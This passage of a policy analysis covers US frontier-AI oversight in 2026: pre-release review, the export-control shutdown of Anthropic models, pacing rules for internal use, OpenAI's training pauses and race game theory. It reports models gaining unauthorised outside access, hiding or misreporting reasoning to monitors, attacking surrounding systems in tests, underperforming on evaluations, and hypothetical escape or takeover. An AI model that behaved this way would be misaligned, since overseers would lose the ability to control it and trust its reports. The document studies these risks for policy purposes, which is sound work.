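*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a November review written by Ziosi and twelve co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment, defends this restraint. A state that writes detailed rules too early may entrench ineffective ones, but waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and gives officials the means to check their claims, which is meant to produce evidence for better rules. The review recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. One co-author has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic, so the review has ties to both the state government and a company the law regulates.

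All three recommendations concern verification, which suggests that California has so far mostly trusted developers. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, identifies a related weakness in state laws, which require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. An official who receives a report of a model's misbehaviour may therefore find that the records needed to explain it no longer exist.

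New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. OpenAI has proposed that Congress write the substance of the three state laws into federal law and then stop states from passing their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). OpenAI also wants a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models.

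### From a voluntary review to export controls

On 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order requires agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities, and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that would get the model early.

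The period comes before the developer plans to release the model to those trusted partners, so it would precede even a restricted stage like Glasswing. People often misdescribe it as 30 days before public release. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance requirement for new models.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order |
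| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| Late June | The government lets more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group only, at the government's request |
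| 30 June | The government lifts its controls on both Anthropic models, and access returns on 1 July |
| 8 July | The government clears GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| Early August | The administration finishes the voluntary framework but does not publish it |
| Early November | The administration refuses to hand over key documents about the framework |

The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic through *export controls*, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Under American law, giving such technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive covered every foreign national, including Anthropic employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers.

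The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak that asked Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders have only the company's account of whether the danger was new. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted a request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

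To get the models back on the market, Anthropic promised the government pre-release access to future frontier models and dedicated research staff. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale could be the most useful result, because the dispute in June was largely about how severe a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model.

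OpenAI faced a milder process and waited 12 days for clearance. The company said it had shared the names of its first GPT-5.6 customers with the government, while RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, describes those customers as entities the government had vetted. Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news", and the company said such a process should not become the "long-term default".

### A licence in practice

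Strictly speaking, the United States still had no licensing system for AI in the summer of 2026, since no rule prevented a developer from releasing a model without approval. Adam Conner nevertheless argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, that the government's actions together amounted to one. Observers on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as the start of an involuntary approval system, and Fortune (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute on a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

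Developers probably find it hard to treat the government's requests as optional. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks after a competitor lost its best products overnight to an intervention by the same government. Both interventions came before the voluntary framework existed, so the agencies could not have been applying its procedures.

Whether a court would allow this is uncertain. Just Security, a law and policy website, argues that judges would quickly stop mandatory preclearance that lacked a basis in statute. That may be true of a general requirement, but export controls are authorized by a statute, and Congress exempted most decisions under it from the usual court review of agency action. Anthropic complied at once and the controls lasted less than three weeks, so courts had little opportunity to consider whether the law allows the government to remove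 a product from the domestic market this way.

By October the US framework for reviewing the most powerful AI models was still secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The non-profit Protect Democracy had sued several agencies for answers, and in mid-September it received 132 pages of records. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found that they contained very little. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in early November the White House's cyber office declined to produce the key documents, despite a September agreement.

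### Who should be able to stop a release

Amodei had asked for a formal system himself. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed that Congress regulate frontier models much as the FAA regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers:

- hacking
- biological weapons
- loss of human control over AI systems
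- automated research that could speed up the other three

If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. It could use that power only for those four dangers, and the law would have to protect companies against political favouritism. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

Amodei says that he would have opposed such a law in 2023 or 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take and legislators would probably have required the wrong tests. He changed his mind because of Mythos Preview. Anthropic, his company, has an interest in such a law because it already runs tests of this kind and a smaller competitor might struggle to pay for them, though a high computing threshold would exempt most small developers. His proposal also explains why, on 12 June, Anthropic accepted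 that the government should be able to block unsafe models but objected to being blocked without a published process.

Other designs give the government less power, or give it power for a shorter time.

| Arrangement | Who tests the model | Who can stop it | If a review is unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses | The Commission, generally after release | The developer may release |
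| SB 53 | The developer | Nobody | There is no state review |
| Executive Order 14409, as written | Federal agencies, if the developer volunteers | Nobody | The developer may go ahead after at most 30 days |
| Amodei's proposal | An authorised third party | The government, before or after release | The essay sets no deadline |
| Center for American Progress proposal | Left to Congress | The executive, temporarily, subject to the courts and perhaps Congress | Left to Congress |

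An evaluator that cannot block a release can still be useful. It may find a fault that the developer wants to fix anyway, and its published warnings may influence customers, insurers or a later court case. If its report is secret, a developer can ignore it with few consequences, unless the government has some other way to punish the company. As written, the executive order neither lets reviewers block a release nor requires them to publish their findings, so the possibility of an export ban is the main reason for developers to heed them. A modest, open power to block would be less arbitrary than a weak review backed by a severe and unpredictable sanction.

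A review deadline protects developers from an agency that never decides. Suppose an agency finishes nine out of ten reviews within 30 days. If developers may release their models after that, one model in ten reaches the public without a complete review, and it is probably one of the hardest to assess. Making developers wait for a decision prevents this, but it delays that model and gives the agency less reason to hurry.

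American drug law has a sensible compromise for first trials in people. A company may begin 30 days after it submits its plans unless the FDA orders a hold, which the agency has to explain. The same rule could work for a hosted AI model, with release allowed after 30 days unless an official finds a problem and orders a hold, giving reasons in writing. The 30 days should start only when the evaluator has the access it needs, since a developer could otherwise use them up by answering questions slowly. Releasing open weights should probably require explicit approval.

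### What testers can find in thirty days

Tests of what a model can do are reasonably quick. If testers ask a model to break into a copy of a bank's network and it succeeds, they know that day that it can. Failure is less informative, because the model might succeed with better tools or a more skilful operator. RUSI notes that developers themselves regard many of their tests as harmless stand-ins for the real danger, with results that depend on the software around the model.

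Establishing that safeguards will hold takes far longer. Suppose a jailbreak takes 10,000 hours of searching to find on average. Twenty full-time testers would put in about 3,500 hours over 30 days and have roughly a 30% chance of finding it. If 1,000 members of the public then each spent an hour a day looking, they would have a 95% chance of finding it within a month. More testers would help, but a popular model will always have far more people attacking it than any agency can hire.

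A model that does well in pre-release tests may still be withdrawn, as Fable 5 was. In the weeks before its launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private firms spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. Yet three days after the launch, the US government ordered the model withdrawn because of a jailbreak. Either the tests had missed something important, or officials had never decided what would count as important. Anthropic's account supports the second explanation, but Anthropic is an interested party.

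A regulator can reasonably judge before release whether a model has dangerous abilities and whether its safeguards are good enough to begin with, but cannot certify that the safeguards will last. It therefore also needs to monitor the model after release and be able to narrow its permitted uses quickly, as California did when it took Waymo's cars off freeways but left them on city streets. The June order did not allow officials to restrict only some uses, so their worries about hacking led them to stop all use of Fable 5, including for translation and tax advice.

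The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns that developers may decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and that the review may be too short to identify the risks. The tests cover only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide a novice through making a pathogen would fall outside the executive order, though Amodei's four categories would include it.

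Testers need access as well as time. Under the EU's code of practice, outside evaluators are supposed to get "appropriate access", but RUSI says the code does not define the term. Developers are also reluctant to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it can penalise them for what it finds. Separating the tester from the regulator would ease that problem, but if developers choose and pay the tester, the tester may hesitate to report problems, like the Boeing employees who certified their own company's aircraft. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests putting independent examiners permanently inside the companies, as the Pentagon does at weapons factories. They would see decisions being made, though examiners who work at one company for years can come to share its outlook.

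### Deciding without published criteria

Officials have good reason to keep part of the process secret. If they published the exact hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers would learn which weaknesses worry the government most. A secret threshold based on ability may also catch an efficient model that a public threshold based on computing power would miss. But this justifies secrecy only about the test questions, not about who makes the decision, how long it may take, what kinds of risk count or how a company can appeal.

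Without such criteria, a developer cannot tell what to fix. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, described an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico reported by the trade publication PYMNTS. He blamed a lack of preparation, saying the administration had dismissed the risks and had not hired the experts it would need to judge them. If he is right, publishing the framework would not be enough, because officials would still need people able to apply it.

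Outsiders also cannot tell whether the government is being cautious or retaliating. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Conner imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or approving a model from a company the president's family has invested in while delaying a competitor's. He offers no evidence that either has happened. The treatment of GPT-5.6 is some evidence against a simple vendetta, because OpenAI was on better terms with the government and still had to restrict its launch. But the public has no written standard for comparing the two decisions, and a fair administration would benefit from one.

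Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model quickly. He wants Congress to make that power temporary, require the government to disclose how it uses the power, and let companies challenge it in court. This is a sound way to handle an emergency in which officials have to act before a full review is finished. Under these rules, the government could still have issued the order of 12 June, but it would have had to explain the order.

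### Who is shut out

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large American companies have read the secret framework, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Safety would require nearly the reverse, because a developer that publishes weights cannot correct a mistake later and so has the greatest need to know in advance what reviewers regard as dangerous.

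Secrecy is also more expensive for a small company. A large developer can afford a Washington office and staff with security clearances, and it can sell its existing model while it waits for approval of the next. A startup with one product may run out of money while it waits. Fortune reports complaints from smaller laboratories, and quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that favours stricter AI rules, objecting to a rulebook that only technology companies can read. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, has co-sponsored a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act that would place oversight under civilian agencies.

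Customers abroad lost the most in June. The order targeted all foreign nationals, so it treated a hospital in an allied country the same as a hostile intelligence service. When the government began to relax the controls, it started with American organisations. RUSI expects this to encourage other countries to develop their own models or rely more on open ones, including Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen. The effect is hard to measure because many governments were already investing in "sovereign" AI. Still, a foreign company now has to consider that Washington could cut off an American model overnight, while an open model on the company's own machines would keep working.

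### Open-weight models from abroad

Approval before release is most valuable for open-weight models, because no one can withdraw the weights once they are published. An American law could require American developers to get approval, but it could do little about a developer in China that posts its weights on a public website. American export controls would not keep such a model out, because they restrict what leaves the country. China's registration rules do not help either, since they protect the Chinese public and apply to services offered in China.

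Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at certain chokepoints. Advanced chips are one, because a developer that cannot buy enough of them will train its next model later or make it less capable. Restricting chips slows the development of foreign models whether or not those models are dangerous.

A government could also ban the use of unapproved foreign models. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether such a ban could be enforced. Officials could probably enforce it against cloud companies and banks, which have licences and reputations to lose, but not easily against a person who had downloaded a model. It would also be unlikely to deter a criminal planning to hack a hospital. The ban would therefore mostly take open models away from law-abiding users, including defenders who use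 them to test their own systems.

Foreign open models thus limit how long it makes sense to hold back an American one. By the rough estimate given earlier, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview could appear around February 2027. If an American agency kept a similar hosted model off the market after that, it would deny the model to honest users while attackers could download something comparable. The agency should review its restrictions whenever a strong open model appears, and relax those that no longer deny attackers any capability.

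An agency can also test foreign models as soon as their weights are public, without anyone's permission. CAISI did this with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. Such testing cannot prevent the release, but the agency can use the results to tell hospitals, banks and software maintainers what attackers can now do and which repairs have become urgent.

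## Pacing rules for development and for use inside the laboratory

The American reviews of 2026 began when a developer was preparing to release a model, and by then its staff may have been using the model for months. Anthropic's employees got Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on AI Futures Notes, a blog run by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. That was fifteen weeks before the public got Claude Fable 5, and a rule that applied only to public release would have had no effect during those weeks.

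### When a model helps to build its successor

An AI company can use a model internally before releasing it, whereas a drug company gains little from a drug that hasn't been approved. The most consequential internal use is *automated AI research*, in which AI models do the research and engineering that produces their successors. This is both deployment and invention, so it is unclear how a law that regulates deployment but exempts invention would apply to it.

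Suppose an agency holds back a model for six months because the model's safeguards are too weak. The developer cannot sell it, but meanwhile its engineers use it to build the next one. After six months, the developer may have a stronger model that the agency has never seen, built partly with one the agency thought unsafe. The delay might even have sped up development, since chips that would have served customers were free for research.

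The main concern in the AI Futures Notes essay is *misaligned* models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. If such a model does most of a company's research, it could pass its goals on to its successor. Testers would examine the successor before release, but by then it might be able to fake good behaviour, influence the people deciding whether to release it, or escape. The essay therefore treats the handover of research to a model as the decisive moment, and public release as too late to prevent this.

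That argument assumes that models will soon do nearly all AI research and will have goals to pass on, and many researchers doubt one or both. Internal use also carries more ordinary risks. Staff can misuse a model, and the model can leave faults in the company's code. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, adds that thieves may steal the weights even if nobody is using them. In 2026, OpenAI models affected outside organisations' systems during internal testing, before any release. By October, Britain's AI Security Institute was warning in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were emerging earlier, during development. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) likewise wants safeguards to cover risky internal uses as well as public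 releases.

### Halting or rationing development

In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for the American government. The group wrote them in about a week, after AI company employees had signed an open letter on pacing, and calls them tentative. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* reports that the group had previously proposed an international slowdown that would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040.

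| Option | What the government would limit | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary halt | All computing power must serve outside customers | Auditors inside the company |
| Computing shares | At least 70%, say, must serve outside customers and 25% must go to published safety research | Auditors inside the company |
| Nine-month rule | Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier may assist AI research | Auditors who can see what each model is doing |
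| Risk cap | The estimated risk of catastrophe must stay below a set level | Several independent assessors with employee-level access |

Under the halt, a company could keep selling its existing models but could not train better ones. Its staff could not use models for research either, because any chips not serving customers would have to stand idle. The AI Futures Project expects this to stop nearly all improvement in frontier models while it lasts. A company that saw the halt coming could generate training data in advance and use it as soon as the halt ended. Engineers could also keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. The halt would also stop safety research that needs chips, which is a good reason to treat it as a stopgap, as the group does.

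Rules on how companies divide their computing power would leave some room for research on making models more capable. A company with 100,000 chips would have to use at least 70,000 to serve customers and 25,000 for safety research, leaving at most 5,000 for improving its models' capabilities. Auditors would have to confirm that the customers were real. Otherwise, a company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with its model and then buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on their customers' data. Those bans would also prevent some ordinary product improvements.

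The 25% share raises a harder problem, because much safety research also makes models more capable, and a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research. The group would make companies publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this share to improve its products would then pay for all of the research while its competitors benefited from it. But companies may keep their best methods out of experiments they have to publish, so the safety research may not apply to their real models. The group suggests starting at about 5%, with approved exceptions for sensitive code, and raising the share once the rules work.

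The group modelled the 70% and 25% shares starting when AI can fully automate programming. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. It assumed that the safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5% of a company's chips would. The rule slowed progress, but most of the extra time came while models were still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and AI can contribute more to safety work.

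A rule based on shares also loosens as a company buys more chips. Suppose a company now uses half its computing power for development and has to cut that to 5%. If it doubles its total computing power every year, it will have as much for development as it did before the cut in a little over three years. The government could lower the share allowed for development as models improved. It would then need to measure the abilities of unreleased models, and companies would have a reason to make them underperform on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually catch this by giving a model extra training on the test tasks, which should reveal hidden abilities.

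### Why the nine-month rule would put the public first

AI companies usually use a new model themselves before they sell it. If only models that finished training at least nine months ago could assist AI research, companies would probably sell a new model before using it for that research.

Mythos Preview must have finished training by about 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's staff began using it. Under the rule, they might have had to wait until late November to use it for AI research, more than five months after the public got access to Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic could have used Mythos Preview for accounting or customer support in the meantime, but it would have earned money from the model mainly by selling it.

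The public would then find many of a model's faults before the company used it to build a stronger one. Governments and outside researchers could also see roughly what AI would be available for the next round of research. But the rule would not force a company to release anything, so a company could keep a model to itself for nine months and then use it for research. The AI Futures Project says only that the rule would probably put public use first.

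The group's model projects faster progress under the nine-month rule than under computing shares while AI is weak, and slower progress once it is strong. This is because a nine-month delay matters more when AI models are improving quickly. In an invented example, the newest model makes researchers 1.2 times as fast and a nine-month-old one makes them 1.1 times as fast, so the rule slows them by about 8%. If the newest model makes them ten times as fast and the older one three times, the rule slows them by 70%. People who doubt that AI will speed up research much can therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to change little.

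Enforcement would depend on deciding what counts as AI research. For example, an engineer might ask a new model to speed up a program that both serves customers and prepares training data. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to decide such cases, and it would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research if companies do not abuse them.

The nine months also need a clear starting point. If they began with a model's original training, a company could add large improvements and call them updates, much as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. If they began again after any further training, companies would hesitate to fix a safety fault. Making an exception for small corrections that auditors had approved would probably work better than either rule.

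Early public release would also let a foreign developer, or a small American one outside the rule, use the new model for its own AI research months before the company that built it could. The AI Futures Notes essay describes helping other developers' research as perhaps the biggest disadvantage of releasing models. A company could block requests for help with AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do, but its classifiers would have to recognise those requests reliably.

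### A limit on assessed risk

Chip counts and model ages are easy to measure, but they indicate danger only roughly. If governments have time to prepare, the AI Futures Project would prefer to limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible catastrophe, and the government would require a weighted average of their estimates to stay below a cap.

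This would reward companies for making their work safer as well as for going slowly. A company that caught a model trying to give its successor the wrong goals could lower its assessed risk by withdrawing the model, or by choosing a less efficient design whose reasoning people can follow.

The group illustrates the cap with assumed figures, not results from its model. In its example, full-speed development takes 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance that AI permanently takes control from people. The cap reduces that chance to around 40%. With three leading companies, the group says, this means allowing each an average risk of about 1% a month.

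A monthly cap on risk can also increase the total risk by slowing development. If the risks are independent, three companies that each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months produce a total risk of about 42%. If the cap slows them down and the same progress takes 36 months, the total rises to about 66%. The government would therefore have to lower the monthly limit as development took longer, or limit the total as well.

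Nobody has a record of estimating such risks correctly, and companies would press assessors to be optimistic. The AI Futures Project accepts that a poorly run risk cap could crowd out simpler rules, and that a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. A biased estimate of a 1% risk is also much harder to expose than an auditor's wrong count of the chips a company used, which others can check. The nine-month rule or computing shares therefore seem better to start with, even if a well-run risk cap would be better in principle.

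### Testing periods and published clocks

A simpler rule would bar staff from using a new model until testers had examined it for a fixed period. Unlike the nine-month rule, this would delay every kind of internal use, but probably for weeks instead of months. Its main purpose would be to produce evidence, and it would not keep the newest models out of AI research for long.

Existing practice gives some idea of how long a testing period could realistically be. miclchen notes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that the EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in 2025 and spent three of them testing it. A month of testing before internal use would therefore be feasible, though companies would have to prepare the tests earlier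 than they do now.

Testing alone will miss some faults. In 2026, OpenAI paused access to a model designed for long tasks after staff use revealed failures that its earlier tests had missed. A fixed testing period would work best as a minimum, followed by limited internal use under close monitoring. The rule would also have to state what happens if the model does badly, since otherwise a company could just wait out the period. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner describes pacing as giving developers enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, which a fixed delay may not do.

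Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose in *Who Can Say No?* that, as a first step, each company publish how long it takes to build a model and how long it takes to check one. Suppose a company takes 180 days to build a model and 60 to check it. If AI assistance cuts the building time to 45 days while checking still takes 60, the company will fall behind on its checks unless it slows down or tests several models at once. Outsiders could see this coming from the published numbers.

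A company could do this immediately, without a new law, its competitors' agreement or a slowdown, so the proposal is easy to adopt but weak by itself. A company's checking time could be short because its checks were careless, so it should also publish what the checks covered and who did them. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to name the person who can stop a system and to show that someone has used or tested the stop. They would add contracts and laws later, because outside evaluators can now warn a company but usually cannot stop it.

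### OpenAI's pauses and internal reviews

OpenAI has tried several of these ideas voluntarily. Its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety policy, already required safeguards during development for any model that reached the highest risk level, "Critical", whether or not the company planned to release it. In August 2026 OpenAI decided that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level in hacking.

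| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | It concludes that Astra may have Critical hacking abilities |
| 18 August | It announces a two-week pause in some training and says that its largest planned run is on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts the large run |
| 1 September | It confirms that Astra is at the Critical level but judges its safeguards good enough for release |
| 20 September to 1 October | It pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
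| 18 November | It publishes its rules for moving models from research to staff use and then to release |

The August pause covered *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had never paused parts of its development over safety before. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring requires additional computing equal to roughly 20% of the computing it covers.

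OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some evidence that the company's work had helped. It describes tests that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests when it had no production safeguards, and Astra never did. The results are encouraging, though OpenAI designed the tests and decided when the evidence was sufficient.

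Less than three weeks after that announcement, a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training again. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), says that OpenAI's monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the work. It has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is useful, but most of the delay in September came before anyone gave the order. In August OpenAI had told staff to pause work after the most serious alerts if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If that rule applied in September, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

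OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company eventually aims to write full safety cases like those used in aviation, but admits this is hard because each new level of AI ability brings unexpected behaviour.

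In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out three stages of a model's life. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | In the company's ordinary systems, with access to its code, internal messages and the internet | Training to behave as intended, classifiers and monitoring |
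| Public release | With outside people and organisations | Training to behave as intended, classifiers and investigations of misuse |

The review before staff use resembles a licence for internal deployment, but OpenAI grants it to itself. A group of the company's leaders may examine the decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. The review is required when a model leaves isolation, so a model can do important work before then. During the research stage, OpenAI once set 10,000 agents to work together on a famous mathematical problem, and models might do valuable AI research in the same way before passing the review. A government that copied OpenAI's system should therefore also require a review before a model begins AI research, wherever it runs.

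Anthropic was slower to accept that it needed a pause, and said days before OpenAI's August announcement that its safeguards made one unnecessary. After discovering that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, it paused some of its work and then resumed most of it under new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the companies' temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing". So far, each company has decided for itself when to pause and resume.

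Independent evaluators working inside the companies could make such decisions easier to verify. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments by evaluators with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators would examine how companies monitor and restrict their internal AI agents and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The public would learn more from these reports than from the confidential summaries that California receives under SB 53. The proposal also includes a way to escalate urgent concerns, though an evaluator who finds a serious fault would still need someone with the power to act on it.

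### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

By late November 2026, many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed that their companies' strongest models could be safely released. Mills (2026) reports this in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources. Some employees think researchers can fix the problems, while others want companies to stop training new models. People inside and outside the companies are also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

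Keeping a model internal prevents the public from misusing it directly and makes it harder for competitors to copy. The public can still benefit from the results. For example, a company that used an unreleased model to prove a theorem could publish the proof without releasing the model. Companies could also offer business or scientific products that draw on a model without giving customers full access to it. This works best where outsiders can check the results. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof, but a company that buys AI-written software may not notice a hidden flaw for years.

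Many of the employees worry that they cannot reliably control the models, and restricting the models to internal use does little to reduce that danger. Mills's sources say that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Such a model may be more dangerous with access to its developer's code than in a restricted public chatbot. An Anthropic spokesperson also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

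Secrecy would also hide the danger from people who might respond to it. Legislators and outside safety researchers would be studying weaker models and could badly underestimate the strongest ones. A few executives, and perhaps a few officials, would control abilities that nobody else had. The AI Futures Notes essay warns that a small group could use them to seize power, even if the model did exactly as it was told. Public release reduces that danger by giving many people similar tools.

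The essay concedes that delaying release probably reduces catastrophic misuse in the short term. It leaves open the effect over the following one to five years, and suggests that delay does harm in the long run because society will be less prepared. The balance may also differ between dangers, since refusing to help with hacking also hinders people who are fixing software, while refusing to help with biological weapons hinders few defenders. For a model whose main danger is misuse, a partial release like Fable 5's still seems better than no release.

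The essay's main recommendation is that a company should not delay public release unless it also slows development and internal use. This is convincing for a model that the company cannot control. The company could isolate such a model and use it only for safety tests until it had better evidence, while telling the government and outside evaluators what the model can do. That would be expensive, because the company would get neither revenue nor faster research from a model it had already paid to train. Employees told Mills they fear executives will choose profits over safety. Limiting the model to internal use would not remove that temptation, since a model that speeds up research is valuable even if nobody outside the company can buy it.

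## Why competition makes restraint hard to sustain

Many of the people calling for AI development to slow down are employees of the companies developing it. They say no company can sustain a slowdown alone, because its competitors would carry on and take its place. Game theory gives a compact version of this argument and makes its assumptions explicit.

### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers each have a new model that needs six more months of safety work. Each can wait or ship early. Each number measures how good an outcome is for a developer, counting its profits and its share of any harm.

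| | B waits | B ships early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A ships early | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to ship or wait, and a higher score is a better outcome. If B waits, A gets 4 by shipping and 3 by waiting. If B ships, A gets 2 by shipping and 1 by waiting. A does better by shipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore ship and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to AI companies.

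A penalty for shipping early makes waiting the better choice if it is larger than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, shipping yields 2.5 against a rival that waits and 0.5 against one that ships, and waiting yields more in both cases. If regulators catch only one early release in four, the penalty has to be larger than 4.

Developers can also discipline each other, because they release new models every few months. Suppose each waits for as long as the other does, but ships early in every later round once the other has broken the pattern. Let δ, the *discount factor*, be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. A developer that always waits gets 3 in every round, and one that breaks the pattern gets 4 once and 2 from then on. Waiting is at least as good if

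3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. Most companies probably care about their next product at least half as much as their current one, so on these numbers restraint looks quite achievable.

But the calculation assumes that each developer immediately sees what the other has done. If a breach stays hidden for k rounds, the cheat collects 4 in each round before punishment begins, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.8, restraint holds if the delay is three rounds but not if it is four. If the breach is never discovered, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. Everybody notices a public launch the same day, but a company can use a model internally for months to build the next one without outsiders knowing.

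Restraint also depends on developers expecting that rivals can punish them later for abandoning it. If a developer believes that whoever first automates AI research will get too far ahead for anyone to retaliate, it has no punishment to fear and will ship or build as fast as it can, even if the belief is mistaken.

Real competitors are also rarely evenly matched. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people choosing between safe and unsafe development responded mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race. They played at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Falling behind drove the unsafe choices. If companies behave similarly, regulators should worry most about the developer in second or third place.

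### What rivals know about each other

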